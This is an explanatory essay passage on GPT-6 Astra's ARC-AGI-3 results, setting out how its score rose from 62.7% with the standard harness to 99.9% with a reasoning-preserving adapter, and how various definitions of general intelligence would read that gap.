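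Scores depend on how many actions a player uses compared with people, and thinking between actions does not count. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency, since a player who understands a game quickly wastes few moves.

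The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. In March 2026 the best AI system scored about 0.5%.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of the low AI scores to the test's official software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and left only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest moves too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model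 wrote about a sixth as much text.

On 3 September the foundation published results for GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls them the Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. These are some of the results on games that are not public, with the cost of each run to the nearest hundred dollars:

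| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledged that this had not happened.

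OpenAI promoted the 99.9% score. It declared an "AGI era" based on that score, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a report by the technology news site The Next Web. Many reports, including The Next Web's own launch coverage, then compared 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large increase in about two months.

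ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When it launched the test, ARC Prize had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world.

### How the positions read the gap

The 37-point gap comes from the adapter, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning but adds no information about the games. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had to rely on written notes would also play worse. The 99.9% is therefore the better estimate of how well the whole system can learn a new game of this kind. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing models from different companies, and it also measures how well Astra selects what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should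 be able to solve the games using only such notes.

Other models also depend on their harnesses. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and that it cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Anyone who calls a system generally intelligent on such evidence has to say whether the system is the network alone or the network with its harness.

For Chollet, both scores are encouraging but incomplete. They count only the actions inside a game, while the experience in his formula also includes Astra's training on text and any practice on similar games. The scores also leave out cost. Human testers cost roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,800 run would have had to cover nearly 1,500 games to match that rate.

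Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition before Astra existed, but would probably see the adapter as another contortion. It carries a model's reasoning through one game without changing the model's weights, so even a score of 99.9% is no reason to raise the zero for long-term memory storage.

The records of Astra's play are some of the best evidence yet for the kind of intelligence that Krakauer and colleagues describe. Astra built and used a simplified model, reducing each screen to a few objects and rules and inventing a shorthand for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". But the games were designed to have little in common, so success doesn't show that Astra can carry a principle from one field to another. The records also show only outward behaviour, so researchers would have to examine the network to learn whether it relies on the same simplified concepts.

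In a different setup that let it write and run code, Astra produced new tools for each game. For one maze, it wrote a program to find paths, then added another for combat and a third to predict the movements of patrols. This set of specialised programs is much what Kilov would expect, but Astra built them itself after encountering the problem, so his account of intelligence describes the programs better than it describes Astra.

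Chilson and Schwitzgebel's advice applies to both numbers. Each harness is a single environment, and neither result is much evidence of how the same model would run a laboratory or a law firm. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. At the end of October 2026, the business news site EconoTimes was still reporting the September scores and noted that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of such work.
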